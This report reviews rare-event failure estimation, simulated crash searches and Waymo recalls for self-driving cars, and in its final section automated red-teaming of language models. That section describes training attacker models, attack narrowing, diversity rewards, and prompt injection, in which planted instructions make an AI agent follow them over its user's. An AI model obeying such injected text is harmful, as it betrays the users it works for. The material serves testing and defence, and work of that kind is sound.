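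Each midpoint is an extra check, and comparing every pair among 20 samples takes 190 checks, so the tester usually compares only some of the samples. Kinnear and DiazDelaO report that branching is less likely than the original method to miss regions and uses its samples more efficiently when there are several regions. Their measure of efficiency counts only the checks and leaves out the computation for grouping the samples, which is reasonable when each check takes a lot of computation. They tested branching only on functions with two inputs. Branching also needs at least one sample that indicates a separate area, so it offers little protection against a black swan.

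*Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) builds an approximate model of the system and chooses which part of the input space to refine next. In most runs on Breitung's function with the misleading slopes, the early estimates of failure probability were too low, so a tester who stopped after the first few steps would have had the wrong answer. These runs later returned to the more probable failure region and estimated it accurately.

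Gao and Karniadakis repair the cross-entropy method by adding a *heavy-tailed* distribution to its proposal. This distribution produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does, so some samples still land far from where the search is concentrating. The method begins with about 20 component curves and removes unnecessary ones. In their experiments, it gave more accurate and stable estimates than the earlier version with less computation. But it gradually reduces the heavy-tailed share during the search, so the protection is weakest at the end.

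In the earlier example, suppose the tester draws 90% of the 10,000 samples from N(4, 1) and the other 10% from a Cauchy distribution, a simple heavy-tailed curve, centred on zero. About 100 samples would then land at −3 or below, and the estimate would be close to the true 0.00138. Its typical error would be about 24%, compared with 27% for plain random sampling and 2.7% for a proposal designed for both regions. But the tester would see that the estimate was rough, instead of trusting one that looked precise but was 44 times too low. With many inputs, a heavy tail protects less because the extra samples have to cover many more directions.

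In 2026, Kanjilal and Bect proposed a directional version of subset simulation. Directional methods pick random directions from the centre of the input space and look along each one for failures. They can therefore find a failure region even when the scores near the centre point elsewhere, but they can still easily miss a region that occupies a narrow range of directions.

Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure. Their method assumes that if an input causes a failure, every more extreme input does too. A safe result then rules out failure for every less extreme input, and the method treats all other inputs as possible failures. It trains a neural network to describe this enlarged failure set, finds the set's dominating points and estimates the set's probability by importance sampling. If the network describes the set poorly, the limit is needlessly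 high but still valid.

The method assumes that more extreme inputs are always more dangerous. This may be reasonable for a braking system, where a shorter gap to the car ahead is always more dangerous. It doesn't hold for a small failure region surrounded by safe inputs, because some inputs beyond the region are more extreme than the failures but still safe. A safe result on one of those inputs would lead the method to rule out the whole failure region.

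### When missing a region does no harm

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), some of whom also worked on the underestimation theorem, argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that requiring every dominating point to be covered is often too strict. They note that an estimate can have an enormous variance and still almost always be accurate, because the variance may come entirely from samples so unlikely that no realistic experiment will contain one. Missing the region those samples would reveal hardly matters if it also makes up a negligible part of the total failure probability.

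They propose judging a method by how close its estimate is likely to be to the truth, which they call *probabilistic efficiency*. Let p₁ be the probability of the region that the proposal targets, p₂ that of the missed region and p their sum. Let q₂ be the chance that a single sample lands in the missed region. With n samples, and except with a chance of at most ε, the relative error is no more than

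√( V / (n p₁² (ε − n q₂)) ) + p₂/p

V is the variance of one sample's contribution from the targeted region, and n q₂ must be less than ε. The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as n grows, provided n q₂ stays small. The second is the missed region's share of the total, and taking more samples within that limit does not reduce it. From this, Bai and colleagues prove that a proposal centred on the single most probable failure is enough in a wide class of problems, provided that failures are rare enough and the sample isn't too large.

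Covering every region can also take a very long time. In one experiment, researchers added random noise to a picture of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a small neural network would misread it. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week of computation, and there may have been many more. Using about 40 points instead of one barely changed the estimate, which agreed with random sampling wherever that was feasible.

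In another, they estimated the chance that a ten-step random walk would cross a limit, using 10,000 samples for each proposal. The proposal with one dominating point gave 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, the one with all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, and a much larger simulation gave 9.51 × 10⁻⁸. The confidence interval with all ten points was about twice as wide because that proposal put samples in regions that contributed almost nothing to the probability.

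These results are weaker evidence about isolated regions than they may appear. In the random-walk case, the parts of the failure set beyond the first point's cut contained about 15% of the failure probability. The estimate was still good because those parts lay close to the targeted one, and about 40 of the 10,000 samples landed in them. The same happened with the handwritten digit, where those parts held about a fifth of the probability and received about 90 samples in 10,000. Only a minute share of the probability was out of the samples' reach. The intervals were also somewhat overconfident. For the digit, nominal 95% intervals based on one point contained the true value in only 87% to 89% of repeats at three of the four noise levels.

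Bai and colleagues changed the random walk so that it could fail by crossing either an upper or a lower limit, with equal probability. When they aimed the proposal only at the upper limit, the estimate was 9.43 × 10⁻⁸ with a margin of 0.63 × 10⁻⁸, about half the 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ given by a proposal that covered both limits. In another example, failures begin at 4 standard deviations on one side and 4.04 on the other. Missing the second region makes the estimate about 46% too low, and 1,000 samples would almost never reveal the omission.

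Bai and colleagues consider an error of this size arguably acceptable, since the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. They say their criterion should complement the older ones, and that covering every dominating point is safer when feasible. A tester who is unsure can draw more samples with the older approach, but theirs works only when the sample size is moderate, so they call for better ways to detect underestimates.

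Their argument doesn't justify the estimate that was 44 times too low, because the missed region there held 98% of the failure probability. The theorem requires the tester to target the most probable failure. The 77 failed runs of subset simulation missed that failure, and the tester could not tell from the results which region was the largest.

### Counting harm instead of failures

Suppose the tester finds the most probable failure region and misses only a minor one. For example, the system fails at 4 or above and at −5 or below, and all samples again come from N(4, 1). The missed region has a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, less than 1% of the total failure probability, so the estimate is excellent by Bai and colleagues' criterion.

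Now let a failure in the missed region do 10,000 times as much harm. If a failure at 4 or above counts as one unit, the expected loss from the two regions is:

- found region: 0.0000317 × 1 = 0.0000317
- missed region: 0.000000287 × 10,000 = 0.00287

The estimate of the loss is now about 90 times too low, although the estimate of the failure probability is off by less than 1%. The two regions contribute equally to the loss when the missed failures are about 110 times as harmful as the others, because they are about 110 times less likely. If the missed failures are much less harmful than that, the original conclusion still holds.

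The same reversal occurs at the pharmacy, where the dangerous pairing causes few of the errors but most of the loss.

Bai and colleagues' reasoning still applies if the tester replaces each region's probability with its expected loss. The second term of their bound becomes the missed region's share of the loss, and the region to target first is the one with the most expected loss. If the ratio of harm between the regions stays fixed, their conclusion becomes safer as failures get rarer. If the two regions began at 6 and −7.5 standard deviations, the first would be about 31,000 times as probable as the second. If failures in the second region were 10,000 times as harmful, they would then account for about a quarter of the loss instead of nearly all of it.

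To use this version, the tester needs an upper limit on how much harm an unseen region could do. That limit has to come from knowledge of the system, such as the pharmacist's reference book, not from the samples.

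## What does scenario search find and miss in automated vehicles?

Developers of self-driving vehicles can't wait for serious crashes to reveal faults, so they use simulators to search for dangerous situations. These searches find crashes that random testing misses. But a search can only find failures that its simulator can produce and its measure of danger can detect. Several recent recalls of driverless taxis concern other kinds of situations, such as stopped school buses and flooded roads.

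### Why road miles are not enough

Arief and colleagues say a self-driving car has to beat a human accident rate of about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is close to the US rate of road deaths. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 200 million miles without such an accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Measuring a rate that low with a typical error of 10% would take about 100 accidents, or 6.7 billion miles.

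Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, driving 200 million miles would take about two years, and 6.7 billion about 64. A larger fleet would cover those distances sooner, but developers keep changing the software, and miles driven with one version are weaker evidence about the next.

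Simulated miles are faster and endanger nobody. What a tester should simulate depends on the goal.

| Goal | What the tester gets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure | A situation in which the car crashes | Whether it would ever happen in traffic |
| Find the most likely failure | The crash that needs the least unusual events | Other kinds of crash |
| Estimate the probability of failure | A crash rate under a stated model of traffic | Whatever the model of traffic leaves out |

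O'Kelly and colleagues object to searching for just any crash, because a tester who doesn't know how likely each crash is can't decide which to fix first. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that falsification also tends to leave much of the failure space unexplored. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that neither stress tests nor probability estimates necessarily cover every scenario, so neither can guarantee how a system will perform.

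### Estimating a crash rate in simulated traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with six cars, including the car under test. To make the other five drive like people, they trained neural networks to imitate drivers in highway videos. One network generated driving, and another tried to tell it apart from the recorded driving. They trained several imitators and fitted a probability distribution to the differences between them. Each simulated run could then draw a new driving style, along with new starting positions, directions and speeds.

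Their danger score was the shortest *time to collision* during a run, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept moving as they were. The score falls gradually as a crash approaches, so the cross-entropy method could use it to guide the search, adjusting its proposal in each round to fit the most dangerous 1% of runs. In the resulting traffic, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it started about 20% faster.

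The researchers tested two driving systems, one that relied mainly on lidar, a laser sensor, and one that used camera images. The adjusted traffic produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling for the lidar system, and up to 18 times as many for the camera system. The gain in precision was often smaller. With 100,000 runs of the lidar system, random sampling put the chance of a time to collision below 0.14 seconds at 20 in a million, give or take 14. The adjusted traffic gave the same estimate, give or take 9. Random sampling would need about two and a half times as many runs to match that precision. At a threshold of 0.20 seconds, where events were about a hundred times as common, the adjusted traffic did not improve precision. These comparisons leave out the runs used to learn the proposal, 500,000 for the lidar system and 20,000 for the camera system.

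The estimates from the adjusted traffic also tended to be low. Across the two systems, seven of the eight were below the best estimate from random sampling, two of them by about two and a half standard errors. The eight aren't independent, since several thresholds share the same runs, and chance may explain the pattern. But the estimates would also be low if the proposal missed some of the dangerous traffic.

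Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE, their method for putting an upper limit on a failure probability, on a simpler problem with two cars. The lead driver changes the throttle at random every four seconds for a minute, so 15 random numbers describe a run. The car behind follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in which a car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap ahead closes.

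Random sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Two adaptive methods gave steady estimates. There was no known true value to check these against, but Arief and colleagues concluded that both were too low because better-equipped methods gave higher estimates. They calculated that Deep-PrAE could assess whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million with 1,000 runs, in about 400 seconds, whereas random sampling would take 3.7 months. Deep-PrAE's assumption about extreme inputs suits this problem because harder braking by the only car ahead nearly always makes a crash more likely.

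Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) also estimated a collision rate for one car following another in *Flow to Rare Events*. Crashes are too rare to provide much training data, so the team trained its proposal to favour situations with a short time to collision. This cut the number of tests by 86.1% compared with sampling from natural driving.

### Searching for the most likely crash

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. Engineers used it early on for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and have since applied it to cars and language models. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. In a car test, the program controls the car's surroundings rather than the car itself. At each step it might choose a pedestrian's acceleration and the size of the car's sensor errors.

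Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a typical reward for a car approaching a crossing:

- At each step before the end, the program loses M points, where M measures how unusual its action was.
- If the run ends in a failure, it loses nothing more.
- If the run ends without one, it loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian.

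If the car and the pedestrian finish two metres apart, the program loses 12,000 points at the end. It can avoid this loss by causing a collision, and it loses the fewest points along the way if ordinary events lead to that collision. The distance term makes the final loss smaller when the car and the pedestrian finish closer together, which guides the program towards a collision before it has caused one.

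Corso and colleagues identify two weaknesses. The program often finds crashes that the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. It also keeps finding crashes similar to those it already has, because a new kind of crash earns no higher reward than a familiar one.

To deal with unavoidable crashes, they used a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which defines a safe distance and a proper response when the distance becomes unsafe. Under the new reward, a crash counted only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the run. The car was not at fault in the most common type of crash found with the original reward. With the new reward, it broke the rules in every recorded crash, and for over a quarter of the run in most of them.

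To find more varied crashes, they added a bonus for crashes in which the vehicles and pedestrians took paths unlike those in earlier crashes. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, running both searches for the same number of iterations.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
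| Cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two types of failure that the original search had missed, though 60% of the results were still of the old type. The program earns the bonus for taking a different path, even if that path leads to the same fault.

The blame rule also involves judgement. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that no set of rules can fully define fault. They ask, for example, whether a car drives correctly if it runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. A search that counts only crashes in which the car broke a rule will also ignore crashes in which it followed the rules but a better driver would have avoided the collision.

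#### A commercial truck in 2026

The studies by Corso and colleagues and by Arief and colleagues both tested the Intelligent Driver Model, which is easier to crash than commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car cutting in front of a self-driving truck and added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. With random errors, the Intelligent Driver Model collided in 40.1% of runs and the commercial planner in none.

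Warner and colleagues then compared random errors with two search methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The latter trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of runs, uses the model to produce new runs, and repeats. Each search method had about 1,000 training runs before the evaluation.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
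| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Adaptive stress testing found by far the most collisions, but they tended to follow a single pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found fewer collisions, with more variety and more plausible errors. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were failures of the planner.

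The 94.6% is the collision rate under errors chosen to cause collisions, not the truck's collision rate in traffic. The random test doesn't establish the rate in traffic either. It produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 670 cut-ins. That limit applies only to the errors assumed in the test. The researchers set these to the worst that a sensor meeting the specification could produce, without measuring a real sensor.

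### Thirteen crashes of five types

In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues tested Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's software for driving cars on public roads. Their program, AV-Fuzzer, varies the speeds and lane changes of the other vehicles. It scores danger as the distance the tested car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance the car needs to stop comfortably.

AV-Fuzzer searches in three ways:

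1. A genetic algorithm keeps the more dangerous scenarios, swaps vehicles between them and changes some manoeuvres at random.
2. When a scenario comes close to a crash, a local search tries small variations on it.
3. When the scores stop improving, the program generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from those least like anything it has tried.

The restarts make the search spend some of its time in places where it has found nothing, which the original form of adaptive stress testing doesn't do. Li and colleagues ran three methods for 10 hours each on a simulated freeway and another 10 hours each on simulated city streets, or about 330 drives per method at 3.6 minutes per simulation. They then let all three run for 200 hours in total.

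| Method | Violations in 20 hours | Types found in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 13 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 5 | 2 |
| Random changes | 1 | 1 |

The violations were crashes in which Apollo was at fault. In one type, Apollo doesn't predict that an overtaking car will cut in, and hits it from behind. Li and colleagues note that a test car from the company Pony.ai had a similar accident with a Tesla in Fremont, California.

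The counts for the first 20 hours are small. If the violations were independent, two equally good searches would differ by as much as 13 to 5 about one time in ten by chance. The number of types found in 200 hours is better evidence, because the other methods still had not caught up after searching ten times as long.

AV-Fuzzer found all five types of violation in its first 20 hours. The next 180 hours added 46 violations but no new types, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the search was saturated. However, those 46 weren't independent, because the local search produces variations on what it has already found. If they had been, the rule of three would limit new types to about 6% of the violations found by further searching.

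The overlap between methods doesn't show that few types of failure remain to be found either. AV-Fuzzer found five types, including both of the types that adaptive stress testing found. If Apollo had ten types and each method found its types at random, there would still be a 22% chance of this happening. In practice, the overlap is likely to be larger than chance would produce, because some types are easier for any method to find. All three methods also ran in the same simulator, changed the same things and used the same definition of a violation, so they would all miss a type of failure that involves a pedestrian or a traffic light, however long they ran.

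### What lies outside a search

Each of these searches could change only a few features of the world.

| Study | What the search could change | What counted as danger |
|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues | Five other cars' driving style, starting positions, directions and speeds | A short time to collision |
| Arief and colleagues | One lead car's throttle | A crash with that car |
| Corso and colleagues | Pedestrians' movements and sensor errors | Coming too close to a pedestrian or car |
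| Li and colleagues | Other vehicles' speeds and lane changes | A crash after following too closely or failing to yield |
| Warner and colleagues | Errors in one car's perceived position | A collision with that car |

None of the searches could have produced a flooded road or a school bus with its stop arm out. With more computing time, they would only have covered the same situations more thoroughly. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their highway recordings don't show how people behave around self-driving cars, but argue that their method can still find dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate. That is reasonable when the model assigns a situation the wrong probability, but the method can't find situations the model can't generate.

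A search can also miss crashes because of how it scores danger. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car, but ended each run when something touched its body. Because a car is longer than it is wide, an object touching its side is closer to the centre than one touching its front. The runs scored as most dangerous therefore included many sideswipes. Suppose a tested car 4.6 metres long runs into another car at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. At impact, the other car is 2.3 metres from the centre, so the time to collision is 0.23 seconds. With a threshold of 0.14 seconds, this crash would not count as dangerous. O'Kelly and colleagues report the bias towards sideswipes and say that testers can easily substitute another definition of danger.

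A score based on distance also misses dangerous behaviour that happens not to end in a near miss. If a car drives past a stopped school bus while the road is empty, its time to collision may stay long. A tester can add a rule against passing stopped school buses, but must first think of it and add school buses to the simulator.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals to let children on or off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between an existing feature, which kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a new method of predicting what other road users would do, introduced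 in August 2025. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it off while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, when its monitoring recorded a car slowing to 5 mph and then driving past. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus, near students who were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open its investigation in October. The agency reasoned that earlier incidents of this kind were likely because the fleet had driven so many miles. But if the fault began with the August release, the fleet drove most of its first 100 million miles before the fault existed.

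Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and by 17 November every affected car had new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all within about seven weeks, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a fleet of this size will reveal such a fault within weeks, but on public roads with children nearby. Measuring how often the fault leads to a car hitting a child would take far more miles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said that it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts as authorities in Texas had asked.

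On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin failed in a different way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The car had stopped correctly, and the error came from the human check that should have made the situation safer. A test that reproduced only the 2025 software fault would not have revealed this failure.

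In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. The inquiry is meant to establish what caused the later incidents, which could be a faulty repair, other faults in the same situation, or both.

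These cases are evidence that failures in unusual situations can go unnoticed even in a fleet that has driven over 100 million miles. They aren't evidence that Waymo neglected school buses because it focused its tests on earlier errors, since the regulators' documents don't describe how it divided its tests between situations.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

A second recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, and its chronology lists no other incident. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone, according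 to NHTSA (2026).

In the flood, as in the January school-bus case, the car detected that something was unusual and then did the wrong thing. Adding errors to the perceived positions of other vehicles, as Warner and colleagues did, would be a poor way to look for such failures. A tester would have to simulate deep water and decide in advance that driving into it counts as a failure, even if the car hits nothing.

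Waymo first responded on the day of the flood incident by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall report in May. The temporary measures reduce the chance that a car encounters a flooded road, but not the chance that it fails on one, so their success depends on how well Waymo can predict which roads will flood.

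## Does automated red-teaming of language models narrow to familiar failures?

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. People first did it by hand, and developers now also train language models to do it. A trained attacker finds far more failures than an untrained one. But in several experiments its attacks also became more alike, and a high success rate can come from only a few kinds of attack.

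### How success trains the attacker

An automated red-teaming loop repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model receives a harmful goal and writes several inputs meant to make the target model carry it out.
2. The target replies to each input.
3. A judge, usually another model, decides whether each reply is harmful.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write inputs like those that succeeded, and less likely to write inputs like those that failed.

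Often the target trains too, by learning to refuse the attacks that worked.

A common method for the fourth step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts at the same goal. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each attempt gets the score

(r − the group's average r) / (the group's standard deviation of r)

Attempts with positive scores become more likely, and attempts with negative scores less likely.

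Suppose an attacker uses two techniques equally often. Technique A works 40% of the time and technique B 10%. The average success rate is 25%, so an attempt with A scores about +0.35 on average and an attempt with B about −0.35. Training therefore makes B rarer, even though B sometimes works and may expose a weakness that A never touches. The thousandth success with A is rewarded as much as the first, so the attacker maximizes its reward by using only A. Once B makes up 1% of attempts, 85% of groups of 16 attempts don't include it. Past successes lead to more attempts of the same kind, just as past finds lead to more visits in the urn model of police patrols.

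Training also neglects goals on which the attacker always fails. If all 16 attempts in a group fail, each one equals the group's average and scores zero, so the attacker learns nothing from them. An attacker that succeeds at a goal 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time.

Training the target can counteract this. If the target learns to resist A, A's success rate may fall below B's, and the same rule will favour B. At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and targets together in *Learning to Attack and Defend* and still found that GRPO tended to make the attacks less diverse. They rewarded the attackers for following an assigned strategy as well as for success. Two recent techniques meant to prevent this kind of collapse did not solve the problem.

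### Three runs that narrowed

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce this finding and follow it over time. The attacker was a version of the open model Qwen2.5, and the target was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful behaviours and was rewarded only for success. After every two attacker updates, the target trained on some of the successful attacks. Tava ran this three times, with 24 attacker updates per run.

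To track progress, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other behaviours after every update. A separate model converted each attack into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Diversity was the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same behaviour, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. Success was the share of behaviours for which the first attack worked against the original, untrained target.

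| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diversity (start = 1) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Final diversity among attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success of the first attack, start to end | 4% to 85% | 0% to 58% | 0% to 77% |
| Most common technique's share of successes in the last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Diversity fell unevenly. It rose to 1.41 after one update in the first run and to 1.66 after two in the second, while the third run started near 1 and declined. The first run stayed above its starting level for eight updates, and later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 in two updates before falling again. A short experiment could therefore have shown that training made the attacks more varied.

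Attack length explains part of the fall in diversity. The attacks grew longer in all three runs, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When attacks of similar length were compared, the measured loss of diversity was 28–32%, down from 37–39%. This correction is rough, because nearly all the later attacks in two of the runs fell into the longest group.

Before training, Tava set a rule that diversity counted as reduced if the estimate and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. The checks after 8 and 16 updates didn't meet this rule, but the checks after 24 did. Tava chose to stop at 24 partly for budget reasons, after seeing that every measurement at update 22 was below 0.75. Stopping after low readings can make a decline look larger and more certain than it is. This is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since in each run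 attacks had become less varied for at least 22 of the 25 behaviours Tava could compare. But all three runs used the same small set of behaviours, and Tava never scored the 380 behaviours reserved for a final test.

The experiment also tested no other reward, such as one for novelty, and included no runs that left the target untrained. Its results therefore don't show how much of the narrowing came from rewarding only success, from training the two models together, or from other training settings.

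The narrowing also didn't stop the attackers from finding failures. With eight attempts per behaviour, the untrained attackers succeeded at least once on four to six of the 26 behaviours, and the trained attackers succeeded on all 26. An overseer gains little from varied attacks that don't work. The trained attackers may miss weaknesses that only the abandoned techniques would expose, but Tava didn't measure those. The list of behaviours was also fixed, so the attackers couldn't drop one kind of harm to concentrate on an easier one, as they might if they chose their own goals.

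### How OpenAI judged diversity

OpenAI reports a better outcome at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model mainly for *prompt injection*, planting instructions in material such as an email or web page so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its production models. GPT-Red could try an attack on the target and use the result to revise the attack before submitting a final version.

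Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red shows "strong diversity across different attack attempts". They base this on "qualitative inspection", meaning that they read the attacks, and don't give a measure comparable to Tava's. Someone reading the attacks can notice a new idea that an embedding would miss, but can't easily judge how thousands of attacks are distributed.

The two accounts agree more than they seem to. In early experiments with a single target, OpenAI's attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, and Tava also used a single target. To prevent this, OpenAI trained attackers against many targets with different strengths, so that no one attack worked on all of them. In one early run with nine fixed targets, attacks that GPT-Red found against one target often failed against others. This is evidence that GPT-Red adapted to each target, but it doesn't establish how many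 techniques it used, because a single technique may need different details for each target.

GPT-Red also beat human red-teamers on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people had attacked AI agents. Wallace and colleagues removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones, which succeeded in far more scenarios. Some of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to test its attacks on the target, since GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched the humans on its first try and did better when it could do the same. The test compared how often GPT-Red and humans could break scenarios that people had devised, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

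OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in the competition's scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. This test could miss a blind spot, because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and the test attacks. Replaying the human attacks gives better evidence, and none of them worked on GPT-5.6. But those attacks were already known, so the replay can't show how well the model would resist people trying to find new ones.

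### Paying for variety

A developer can reward the attacker for trying something new. Tava cites *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which adds such a reward, and other work that rewards attacks for differing from past attempts.

The size of such a reward is hard to choose. Suppose each success earns one point, and a familiar technique works 80% of the time and a new one 10%. If every new attempt earns a bonus, the bonus must exceed 0.7 points for the new technique to score higher on average. A new attack that always fails then earns more than 0.7 points, compared with one point for a familiar success. If only successful new attacks earn the bonus, each must earn more than eight points in total.

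The developer also has to define "new". Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, note that attackers have inflated wording-based novelty scores by changing letter case and adding irrelevant text. Their system counts techniques instead, so these changes do not raise the score.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports mixed results with a diversity reward. In some runs the reward led to more varied attacks and more success on unfamiliar goals, but in others training became unstable and produced very poor attackers.

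Their main method instead got variety by changing the attacker's instructions. Another model suggested specific examples of each harmful goal and ways to disguise a request, and the attacker received different combinations of these. Training raised the attacker's success rate on familiar goals from 34% to 85%. Its successful attacks were slightly less diverse than the untrained attacker's, but among trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to be more diverse. So more successful attackers aren't always less varied, especially when something other than the attacker chooses what to try next.

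#### Keeping a place for each category

*Quality-diversity search* keeps an archive with a separate cell for each kind of result. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), as Damianakis and Psounis describe it, looks for an attack to fill every cell in a grid of risk types and attack styles. In a typical archive, a new attack competes only with the best one already in its cell. If the grid has ten risks and ten styles, a thousand successful attacks with the same risk and style fill only one of the 100 cells, so the search still has 99 to work on.

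An empty cell in the archive can mean that the target is safe there or that the attacker isn't good enough to find a failure. The archive doesn't show which, but unlike a success rate, it does show where the search has found nothing.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched for six categories of failure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The search had to keep its prompts varied and find failures across the categories. They then removed one requirement at a time to test what happened without it.

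| Search | Failures found | Categories reached | Diversity score of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No requirement to vary prompts | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No requirement to cover categories | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |

Without the category requirement, the search found almost as many failures, but all of them were in two categories. A developer who looked only at the total, or at the variety of the prompts, would hardly have noticed this. These results are for one small model, and a different set of categories might have given a different pattern.

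### What the 2026 coverage results show

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that red-teams AI agents in simulated settings such as banking and travel. A vulnerability counts as distinct if it has a new combination of consequence, attack method and place where the hostile text appears. One part of the system explores combinations that it hasn't confirmed, while another exploits promising ones by repairing attacks that partly succeeded and trying variations.

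Exploitation alone succeeded in 45.5% of tests but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while exploration alone succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. A developer choosing between them by success rate would have picked exploitation, which found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Together they succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 vulnerabilities. This gain is harder to interpret because each part could propose up to eight tests a round, so the pair may have run twice as many tests as either part alone.

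Measuring coverage can also change which defence looks best. A defence called PI-Guard reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while another, MELON, reduced it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard.

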